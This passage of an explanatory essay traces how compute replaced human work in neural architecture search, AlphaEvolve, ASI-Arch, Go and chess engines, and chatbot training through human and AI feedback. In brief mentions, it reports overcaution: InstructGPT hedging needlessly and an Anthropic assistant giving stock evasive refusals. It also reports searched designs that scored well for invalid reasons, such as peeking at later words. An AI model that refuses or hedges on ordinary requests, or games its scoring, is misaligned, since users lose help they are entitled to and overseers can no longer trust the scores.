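Much of this result comes from the search space, the set of designs from which the program may choose. In the space that DARTS used for pictures, a candidate is a small cell with four nodes. Each node takes two earlier outputs and applies one of a handful of operations to each, such as a 3 × 3 convolution. That allows roughly a billion different cells, and the program has to choose two, so even thousands of random draws cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If those draws still turn up a network almost as good as the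 best search can find, good networks must be common in the space. They are common because people chose the operations, the size of the cell and the way to stack 20 cells into a network, so the search replaced the last part of the architect's work and left most of the rest to people.

ProxylessNAS, another search method in Li and Talwalkar's comparison, had an error of 2.08% with 5.7 million weights, better than the best hand-designed network listed, which had 2.31% with 26 million. But ProxylessNAS searched a different space, and Li and Talwalkar could not tell how much of the gain came from the space and how much from the search. They also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods, and none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

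Architecture search therefore created new work for people, who had to design the search space, tune the search and check whether it had worked. Checking was also expensive. Li and Talwalkar's experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Building in less

A search over filter sizes can only produce convolutional networks, so it could not have found the Vision Transformer, which came from asking whether image recognition needs convolution.

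Convolution builds in two assumptions about images. The first is locality, which means that pixels close together are the most relevant to each other, so a unit in an early layer takes input only from a small square. The second is translation equivariance, which means that if an object moves, the network's response moves with it. These assumptions greatly reduce how much the network has to learn. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 weights, while a 3 × 3 filter has 27, and every position in the picture helps to train them.

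*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the Transformer, an architecture that other researchers at Google had designed for translating text, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts a picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and treats each square like a word. For each square, every layer computes a weight for every other square and takes a weighted average of their contents, an operation called self-attention, so opposite corners can influence each other in the first layer. A learned list of numbers marks each square's position, but at the start of training these lists contain no information about which squares are neighbours.

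In the terms of Domingos's argument about spam rules, this network has a much larger hypothesis space and should need more examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how many. They compared Vision Transformers with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, on data sets of different sizes:

- With ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the ResNets were more accurate.
- With 9 million pictures from JFT, a labelled collection belonging to Google, a small Vision Transformer was still much worse than a ResNet that cost about the same to run.
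- With 90 million pictures from the same collection, the Vision Transformer was better.
- With all 303 million, the largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for the largest ResNet.

The two lines cross somewhere between 9 and 90 million pictures. With more data, the network does better by learning the regularities of images from the data, and to some extent it learns the ones that convolution builds in. After training, neighbouring squares had similar position lists, and some parts of the early layers attended only to nearby squares, much as a convolution does. Adding convolutional layers at the front helped small models slightly and made no difference to large ones.

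Given enough data, the Vision Transformer needed less computing than the ResNet, even though it had less structure built in. The largest Vision Transformer took 2,500 core-days on TPUs, Google's own machine-learning chips, while the largest ResNet took 9,900. In a more controlled comparison, Vision Transformers reached the same accuracy with a half to a quarter of the compute. But they needed more data, and few groups outside Google had 303 million labelled pictures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a version without labels, by having it fill in hidden squares, but it was 4 points less accurate than the same model trained with labels.

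The saving in human labour also differs from the one architecture search was meant to bring. Dosovitskiy and colleagues could reuse Transformer code written for language with almost no changes. People still designed the architecture, but they no longer needed a separate one for images, so the work per application fell although none of it was automated.

### Language models that rewrite code

Zoph and Le's controller chose from a fixed set of options, whereas a language model can in principle write any program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known system that uses a language model to search this way. It keeps a collection of programs and repeatedly asks a language model to improve some of the better ones. It then runs and scores the new programs and adds those that do well to the collection.

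Google has used AlphaEvolve mostly on the code around its models. Training a large model consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which a chip does in blocks, or tiles. The best way to divide the tables depends on the chip. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve found a way that made one important multiplication routine for its Gemini models 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve needed no description of the hardware, because the measured running time was enough to guide it. The two percentages imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even a perfect version could not have saved much more than that. If a training run cost $100 million, a 1% saving would be $1 million. Google DeepMind also claims a speed-up of as much as 32.5% for FlashAttention, a routine for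 computing attention, and says that such work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' time.

Google Cloud reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the chip's human designers checked that the new circuit was correct, rather than relying on the automatic score alone.

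These tasks suit the method because a machine can do most of the judging. It can check that a faster multiplication routine gives the same answers as the old one, and measure its speed. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) relies on this in applying the method to GPU code, and its evaluator gives the language model error logs and timings as well as a score. But people still have to set this up. For *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculation on encrypted data, a programmer first supplied expert instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. *Magellan* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to write the rules compilers use to optimise code, thanks six people for providing the problems. In mathematics the preparation can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and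 rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, because they often recognised requirements they had left unstated only when they saw the early results.

The method has spread quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on freely available language models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of a Google update from May 2026, reports that AlphaEvolve is now part of Google's regular infrastructure and took two days to find cache-management rules that would previously have taken people months to find. These are Google's claims about a product it has an interest in selling.

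### The ASI-Arch claim

Faster code does not change a model's architecture or what it can learn. In July 2025, a Chinese group claimed to have automated architecture design as well. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of language models that propose an architecture, write the code, train the network and analyse the result before the next attempt. The group presented it as a step beyond earlier architecture search because nobody had to define the space of designs. The paper originally had a grander title, and its first abstract, reproduced in the study blog *2025 SII GAIR AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), reported 106 record-setting designs, while the revised version reports 105.

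ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. Ordinary self-attention compares every word with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention is a family of designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length. Starting from the human-designed DeltaNet, ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on very small models, and about 1,350 of the new designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of these at a larger size, which left the 105 designs, and trained the best five at 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, not counting the language models. Xu and colleagues estimate that an expert normally needs months to produce a leading design.

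The best of the five scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet on average over 14 tests. Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points above it. There are several reasons to be careful with this:

- The gains are small for models of this size. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, writes that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures at 1.3 billion weights, even with 100 billion words or word fragments of training text. ASI-Arch's finalists had 15 billion.
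- Picking the top few of more than a thousand candidates favours lucky ones. On the tests that had guided the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on average. On six tests that had played no part in it, they beat it by 0.29.
- The new designs use more compute. They trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed between 1.4 and 2 times as much memory, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same time.

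Xu and colleagues repeated a shortened version of the search twice and saw similar progress. Design rules drawn from the results also improved three other families of models, two of them only slightly. No other group appears to have published a replication.

ASI-Arch also drew heavily on human research. Xu and colleagues condensed about 100 papers on linear attention into a library for it. A language model attributed 52% of the ideas in the designs to that library, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original invention. Among the 105 best designs, the share of original ideas was under 7%. People may not be needed to compile the library for much longer, since a version compiled by a language model did about as well, though only in a single short run.

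More of the human work went into the machinery around the search. A network can score well for invalid reasons, for instance because its prediction of a word depends on the words that come after it. Xu and colleagues therefore had their system, ASI-Arch, discard any design whose training loss (its average prediction error) was suspiciously low, and test whether changing later words affected the predictions for earlier ones. They compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose imitation of AlphaEvolve, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced a working design that met the requirements in 37.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve.

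## Go and chess: learning without human games

Xu and colleagues had to guard against designs that scored well for invalid reasons. Board games largely avoid that problem because the rules determine who has won. Early chess and Go programs used knowledge that experts had written down or left in game records. By 2017, the best Go program learned entirely from games against itself. Sutton's essay uses both games as examples, and compute has probably replaced human work more completely in them than anywhere else so far.

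### Deep Blue's evaluation function

A chess program looks ahead by trying out moves and the replies to them. It can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stops at some point and estimates who is ahead, using a formula called its evaluation function. In IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, specially designed chips computed this function. They recognised about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of several pieces, and added up a value for each. According to the team's slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, the aim was to include every evaluation term from chess books and further terms for every known weakness of computer players.

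The engineers, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, set most of these values by hand, although automatic tuning already existed. In *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a programmer who worked on Deep Blue's predecessor recalls writing software in 1988 that fitted the values by least squares. The evaluation of a position P was a sum Σ AᵢFᵢ(P), where each Fᵢ measures one feature of the position. People still had to think of the features, and the software looked for the best weights Aᵢ.

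Deep Blue had 480 of these chips in a 30-node supercomputer, and together they examined 200 million positions a second on average. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, attribute its success to several things, including the search hardware, the complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. So the massive search that Sutton credits was combined with a great deal of expert knowledge.

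### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, no researcher managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go.

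DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, got the knowledge from game records instead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks in three stages and then combined them in a search.

1. A policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, learned to predict what strong players would do. It trained on 28.4 million positions from a collection of 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on an internet server. This took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. The network's first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.
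2. A copy of this network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day. As with Zoph and Le's controller, training made the moves of a winning game more likely and those of a losing game less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. A value network learned to estimate from a position who would win. When it trained on the human games it memorised their results, because positions from one game are nearly alike and share one outcome. The team therefore generated over 30 million games by self-play and took a single position from each. The error on unfamiliar positions fell from 0.37 to 0.23.
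4. During a match, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of that move so far, and the bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability and N counts earlier visits. The search thus begins with moves an expert might play and shifts towards those that turn out well. To judge a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast game played out to the end. Finally AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

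AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Compute had already replaced human games in the third stage, but the search still relied on them. It worked better with the network that only imitated people than with that network's improved copy. Silver and colleagues write that this is presumably because people choose from a wider range of promising moves. The programmers also supplied 48 layers of input for each position. Some of these gave the outcome of a ladder, a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board.

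Training the three networks took about 1,450 GPU-days, or $35,000 at the $1 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, not counting the self-play games for the value network. If each of the 160,000 human games lasted half an hour, the players spent 160,000 hours in total, and DeepMind did not pay for their time.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Its single network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and 1 for the expected result. Training repeats the following loop.

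1. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations guided by p and v. It records the proportion of visits that each move received, π. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually a better guide than p.
3. The program chooses moves from π for both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
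4. Each position becomes a training example, together with its π and z. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ, plus a small penalty on large weights. This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the moves that the search preferred.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

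The search now supplies the example moves that human players supplied for AlphaGo. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better moves to copy.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips against its opponent's 48. Self-play used far more hardware than the match. At 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games take about 109,000 hours. If each machine played one game at a time, finishing in three days required about 1,500 machines running at once.

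The 100–0 score exaggerates what the program gained by giving up human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new architectures on the same data, replacing the old convolutional layers with a residual network, the design that had won the ImageNet contest in 2015, improved play by over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. (On the Elo scale, a player 200 points ahead should win about 75% of games.)

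AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learning method, but started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days and played 29 million games, beat it 89 games to 11. Even this comparison is imperfect, since the two may have had different amounts of training.

The team also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. It predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. Yet the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Predicting experts' moves is a different goal from winning, and a network trained to imitate experts is rewarded for reproducing their mistakes. According to the paper's figures, the self-taught network was also better at predicting who would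 win professional games, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network, although the paper's text states the opposite.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to favour others that professionals did not know. It learned ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

AlphaZero, its successor, applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It became stronger than the leading programs in both games, and *Learning to Play* calls it the first program that was both general and strong. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million.

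### KataGo and the price of doing without knowledge

AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. This took 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's total. KataGo also started from random play and used no human games, so the saving shows roughly how much compute a designer's ideas can replace.

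To see where the saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in runs of about two days and estimated how much longer training took to reach the same strength without it.

| Technique | Type | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching thoroughly on only some moves | General | 1.37 times as long |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | General | 1.25 |
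| Letting each part of the network use information from the whole board | General | 1.60 |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 1.65 |
| Inputs such as ladders, and shortcuts for ending games | Go-specific | 1.55 |

The first technique deals with a conflict in self-play. Each game yields only one result, so playing many quick games is the best way to train the network's estimates of who will win. But the network learns good moves only if the search is thorough enough to improve on the network's own guesses. KataGo searches thoroughly on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, and trains only on the thoroughly searched moves.

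The gains from the general techniques multiply to a factor of about 3.6, and those from the Go-specific ones to about 2.6. Together they account for a factor of 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu thinks the short runs understate the benefits, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended, and that differences in infrastructure and implementation explain some of the rest. The boundary between general and Go-specific techniques is not sharp. For example, predicting who will own each point helps because a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board went wrong, and Wu expects the same idea to work wherever an outcome is made up of separate parts.

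At a dollar per GPU-hour, ELF's training cost about $650,000 and KataGo's about $12,000. The difference would pay an expert $100 an hour for 6,400 hours, more than three years of work. KataGo's figure covers only the final run, and Wu doesn't say how long the design took, but anyone can now use the published methods for free. KataGo's developers later used much of the saved compute to train a stronger program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's latest networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the first run and more than half of what ELF had used.

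### Stockfish drops its hand-written evaluation

Hand-written knowledge lasted longer in chess. Experts wrote the evaluation function of Stockfish, an open-source program, from chess concepts and adjusted it through many test games. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that takes basic inputs such as piece positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network trained on evaluations of millions of positions, produced by searches of moderate depth. Before the network existed, such searches presumably used the experts' function, so the network would have learned indirectly from their work.

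The developers kept the old evaluation function for five releases in case it could still help, then deleted it in July 2023. They explained in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* that it was probably the best of its kind, but that it had become unimportant to the program's strength and made up roughly a quarter of the code. Stockfish's wiki, as quoted in the forum post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, rates it about 250 Elo points below the network, a gap at which the weaker player would expect to score about 19%. Stockfish has dropped only half of the Deep Blue design, because it still uses a conventional search method that programmers wrote.

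### Why self-play was enough

ImageNet needed human labellers because a picture does not come with its correct label, whereas the rules of Go always give the correct result of a finished game. The rules also let a program work out what the board will look like after any move, so it needs only compute to play millions of games, without a human opponent or a real board. Playing against itself also gives the program an opponent of its own strength, which helps because a beginner who only faced champions would lose every game and learn little from the results.

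Even exact scoring required some human design. People end a game of Go once they agree on who owns which area, and programs that play at random can't make that judgement. Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result wherever play stops. They list the other knowledge they built in: the rules, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero later did without the knowledge of rotations and reflections and still played slightly better.

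People had also designed the network and the search method, though a program tuned some of the search settings. The AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors, including Fan Hui, the champion whom the first AlphaGo had beaten. Their work replaced that of experts who wrote down Go or chess knowledge, and most of it carried over from one game to the next.

Few tasks besides Go and chess can be both simulated easily and scored exactly. A robot can't practise a million times without wearing out, and no rule gives the exact value of an essay. Mathematics and programming come closer because a program can check many answers, and developers later trained language models on such problems without human demonstrations.

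An exact score doesn't ensure that a program has practised everything it may meet. In self-play, KataGo trains mainly on positions that its own style of play leads to. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained opponents to exploit KataGo, and they beat it by drawing it into serious blunders.

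## Chatbots: written demonstrations, human ratings and their replacement by model feedback

Unlike the result of a game of Go, the quality of a summary or a piece of advice cannot be determined by a rule. Chatbot developers therefore paid people to write example answers and to judge the chatbot's own, and later gave part of this work to other language models. Both jobs became important only after pretraining had largely removed the need to label text separately for every task.

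### Examples in the prompt instead of labelled data sets

In 2019 developers usually pretrained a language model and then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples of a single task. Sorting film reviews required one labelled set, and answering questions about a paragraph required another. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the typical size of such a set at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

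They tested a way around this with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They put a few worked examples of a task and a new case into the model's input, or prompt, and let GPT-3 continue the text, without changing its weights. GPT-3 could pick up a task this way because it had been pretrained, mostly on web pages that people had written for other purposes.

One of the tests was SuperGLUE, a collection of eight reading and reasoning tasks. GPT-3 was given 32 examples of each task, or 256 in all, and scored 71.8. BERT-Large, a model with about 300 million weights trained on SuperGLUE's 125,000 labelled examples, scored 69.0. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large. But the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy still had to pay for labels.

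GPT-3's scores also varied widely around this average. It picked the more plausible cause or effect of an event 92.0% of the time, close to the record of 94.8%. It was right only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, when deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. BERT-Large, trained on labelled examples, scored 69.6% on that task. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings of the task without success, and noticed that GPT-3 was often weak at comparing two sentences.

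GPT-3 was similarly uneven at translation. From Romanian into English, it came within half a point of the best system on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. That system used 608,000 translated examples, while GPT-3 was given at most 64. From English into Romanian, GPT-3 scored 21.0, against a record of 38.5. About 93% of the words in its training text were English, so that text contained far more good English than good Romanian.

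### Contractors who wrote and ranked answers

GPT-3 continued the text it was given, which is different from doing what somebody asks. In one case, it was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it replied with a list of other story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT.

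OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and chose them with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, and the researchers wanted these to average about 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. ImageNet's workers had needed almost no training, but these contractors got detailed instructions and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. Of the 19 who answered a survey, nearly 90% had a university degree, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis.

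Training had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set had 12,725 prompts, of which the contractors had written 11,295 themselves and OpenAI's customers 1,430. Some of the contractors' prompts combined the same instruction with different examples, so the number of separate writing tasks was smaller.
2. For each of 33,207 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives a single number, r(x, y).
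3. In reinforcement learning, the model from the first step answered 31,144 customer prompts for which nobody had written or ranked anything. The reward model scored the answers.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each one gave the reward model between 6 and 36 comparisons (fewer if the contractor declared ties). For each prompt, training reduced

−2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

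where the sum runs over the pairs, y₊ is the answer the contractor preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the penalty for the pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the penalty 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, the penalty is 2.13. Only differences count, so the reward model can learn a numerical score from people who only say which answer is better.

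The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose ratings it had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. It could therefore stand in for a rater fairly well, and in the third step it scored 256,000 attempts, so compute was already replacing a large amount of human judgment.

An answer can also get a high score because the reward model is wrong about it. The team therefore subtracted a penalty, β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), from each reward, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y for prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model from the first step, and β was 0.02. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the answers it learned by imitation. The team also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the training, because reinforcement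 learning alone made the model worse at several public language tests.

### What the contractors' work achieved

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a prompt with examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The small model's advantage over the large one was that it attempted the task the user had set. It didn't necessarily know as much, and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size.

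The team also fine-tuned the large GPT-3 separately on two public collections of conventional labelled tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these two models 78% and 79% of the time. Even the model trained only to imitate the 12,725 demonstrations did slightly better than both. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Customers mostly wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas.

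Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). The imitation step took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, which is 1.6% of the pretraining compute. If a GPU costs $1 an hour and performs 30 trillion operations a second, pretraining would have cost about $2.9 million and the reinforcement learning about $48,000. The contractors' pay is harder to estimate. At an assumed five minutes per demonstration, ten minutes per ranking and $20 an hour, producing the training data would have taken about 6,600 hours and cost about $130,000. On these assumptions, the contractors' pay would have exceeded the cost of compute in post-training but made up only about 4% of the total cost, including pretraining.

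Human ratings also passed on the raters' habits. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They stress that they trained the model on the preferences of contractors who followed rules written by OpenAI's researchers, not on the preferences of people in general.

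### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, another AI company, had a similar problem with ratings for harmlessness. Its crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to objectionable requests, so its assistant often gave a stock refusal. The usual correction would have been to collect new ratings under new instructions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) instead replaced the human ratings for harmlessness with the judgments of a language model, guided by a short list of written principles.

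1. A model that people have trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke harm. Asked for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer accordingly. The model notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, in this case to advise against it. The program repeats the criticism and revision with other principles, up to four times.
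4. The team fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful answers.
5. The new model gives two answers to each harmful request. A second model, the feedback model, reads both and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label.
6. The team trains a reward model on these labels and uses it for reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT.

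The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness, and the reward model also trained on 135,296 of these. People had written 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model wrote another 140,335 after seeing some of them as examples. People also wrote the principles and sample criticisms that guided the model, and crowd workers made over 18,000 comparisons to test the results.

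In those tests, the model trained with AI feedback was less harmful than the one trained with human feedback at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was not quite fair to the human ratings, because the testers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas most of the human training data came from a time when raters favoured evasive answers. The change in preference also shows an advantage of AI feedback, since Anthropic could change which answers were preferred by editing a few sentences and running the feedback model again.

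People still had to check the results of model feedback and correct its faults. After too much reinforcement learning, the model became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies, so Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They also found that when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%. Restricting them to between 40% and 60% led to better behaviour.

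### AI ratings compared with human ratings

Anthropic had mixed the two kinds of feedback, so it was unclear how well AI ratings would work on their own. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained some copies of a small model, PaLM 2 XS, with ratings from people and others with ratings from the much larger PaLM 2 L. Human evaluators then compared the trained models' outputs with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

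| | Human ratings | AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Estimated cost per rating | $0.67 | $0.06 |

The small differences in the first four rows do not show that either kind of rating is better. The length adjustment matters more, because both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model and evaluators tend to like longer answers. When the summaries are equal in length, the trained models' lead over an even split shrinks by more than half.

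The cost figures are rough. The AI figure uses GPT-4's list price in 2023, although PaLM 2 did the rating, and the human figure uses a Google labelling service's price for reading about 300 words. Neither includes the cost of setting up the work or training the raters. At these prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's experiment would have cost about $122,000 with human raters and about $11,000 with a model.

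PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with agreement of 73–77% between people, but they had kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident, which makes agreement more likely. The best agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. The labelling model also had to be large, because PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 63% of the summary pairs. Smaller models were especially prone to position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The team reduced this bias by asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the compute.

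In a further experiment, the model being trained started as an exact copy of the model judging it, which marked each reply from 1 to 10. Human evaluators preferred the trained copy's dialogue to the original's 66% of the time. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-improvement, and a plausible explanation is that recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model that rates itself has no rules of the game to correct its mistaken judgments, so the experiment needed human evaluators at the end.

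### Models in place of crowd workers

Language models also began to do the older kind of labelling. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Mechanical Turk, the site that ImageNet had used. Both classified 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic and the author's stance, among other things. ChatGPT got instructions but no examples. On average it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers, and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the workers' price.

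ChatGPT was also more consistent than both the crowd workers and trained annotators. However, a model can make the same mistake consistently, and measuring accuracy required correct answers from another source. Other comparisons had mixed results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes a method in which GPT-3.5 first explained some examples and then labelled new ones. This method beat crowd workers on one of three tasks and equalled them on the other two.

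The saving per label is large, but the total saving may be smaller than that suggests, because GPT-3 and its successors had already made many such labels unnecessary. A company that wants to sort its messages can often have the model sort them directly. Labels from a model are most useful when the company wants to train a small, cheap classifier to handle millions of messages.

### How many demonstrations a chatbot needs

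The demonstrator's job also shrank in at least one respect, the number of examples needed. *LIMA* (2023) describes a model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any ratings. Evaluators tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52 times as many examples, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They judged LIMA at least as good as Google's Bard on 58% of prompts, though they generally preferred GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

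A thousand examples can be enough if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and the model only has to learn how an assistant replies. LIMA's examples were less effective at teaching it what to refuse. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

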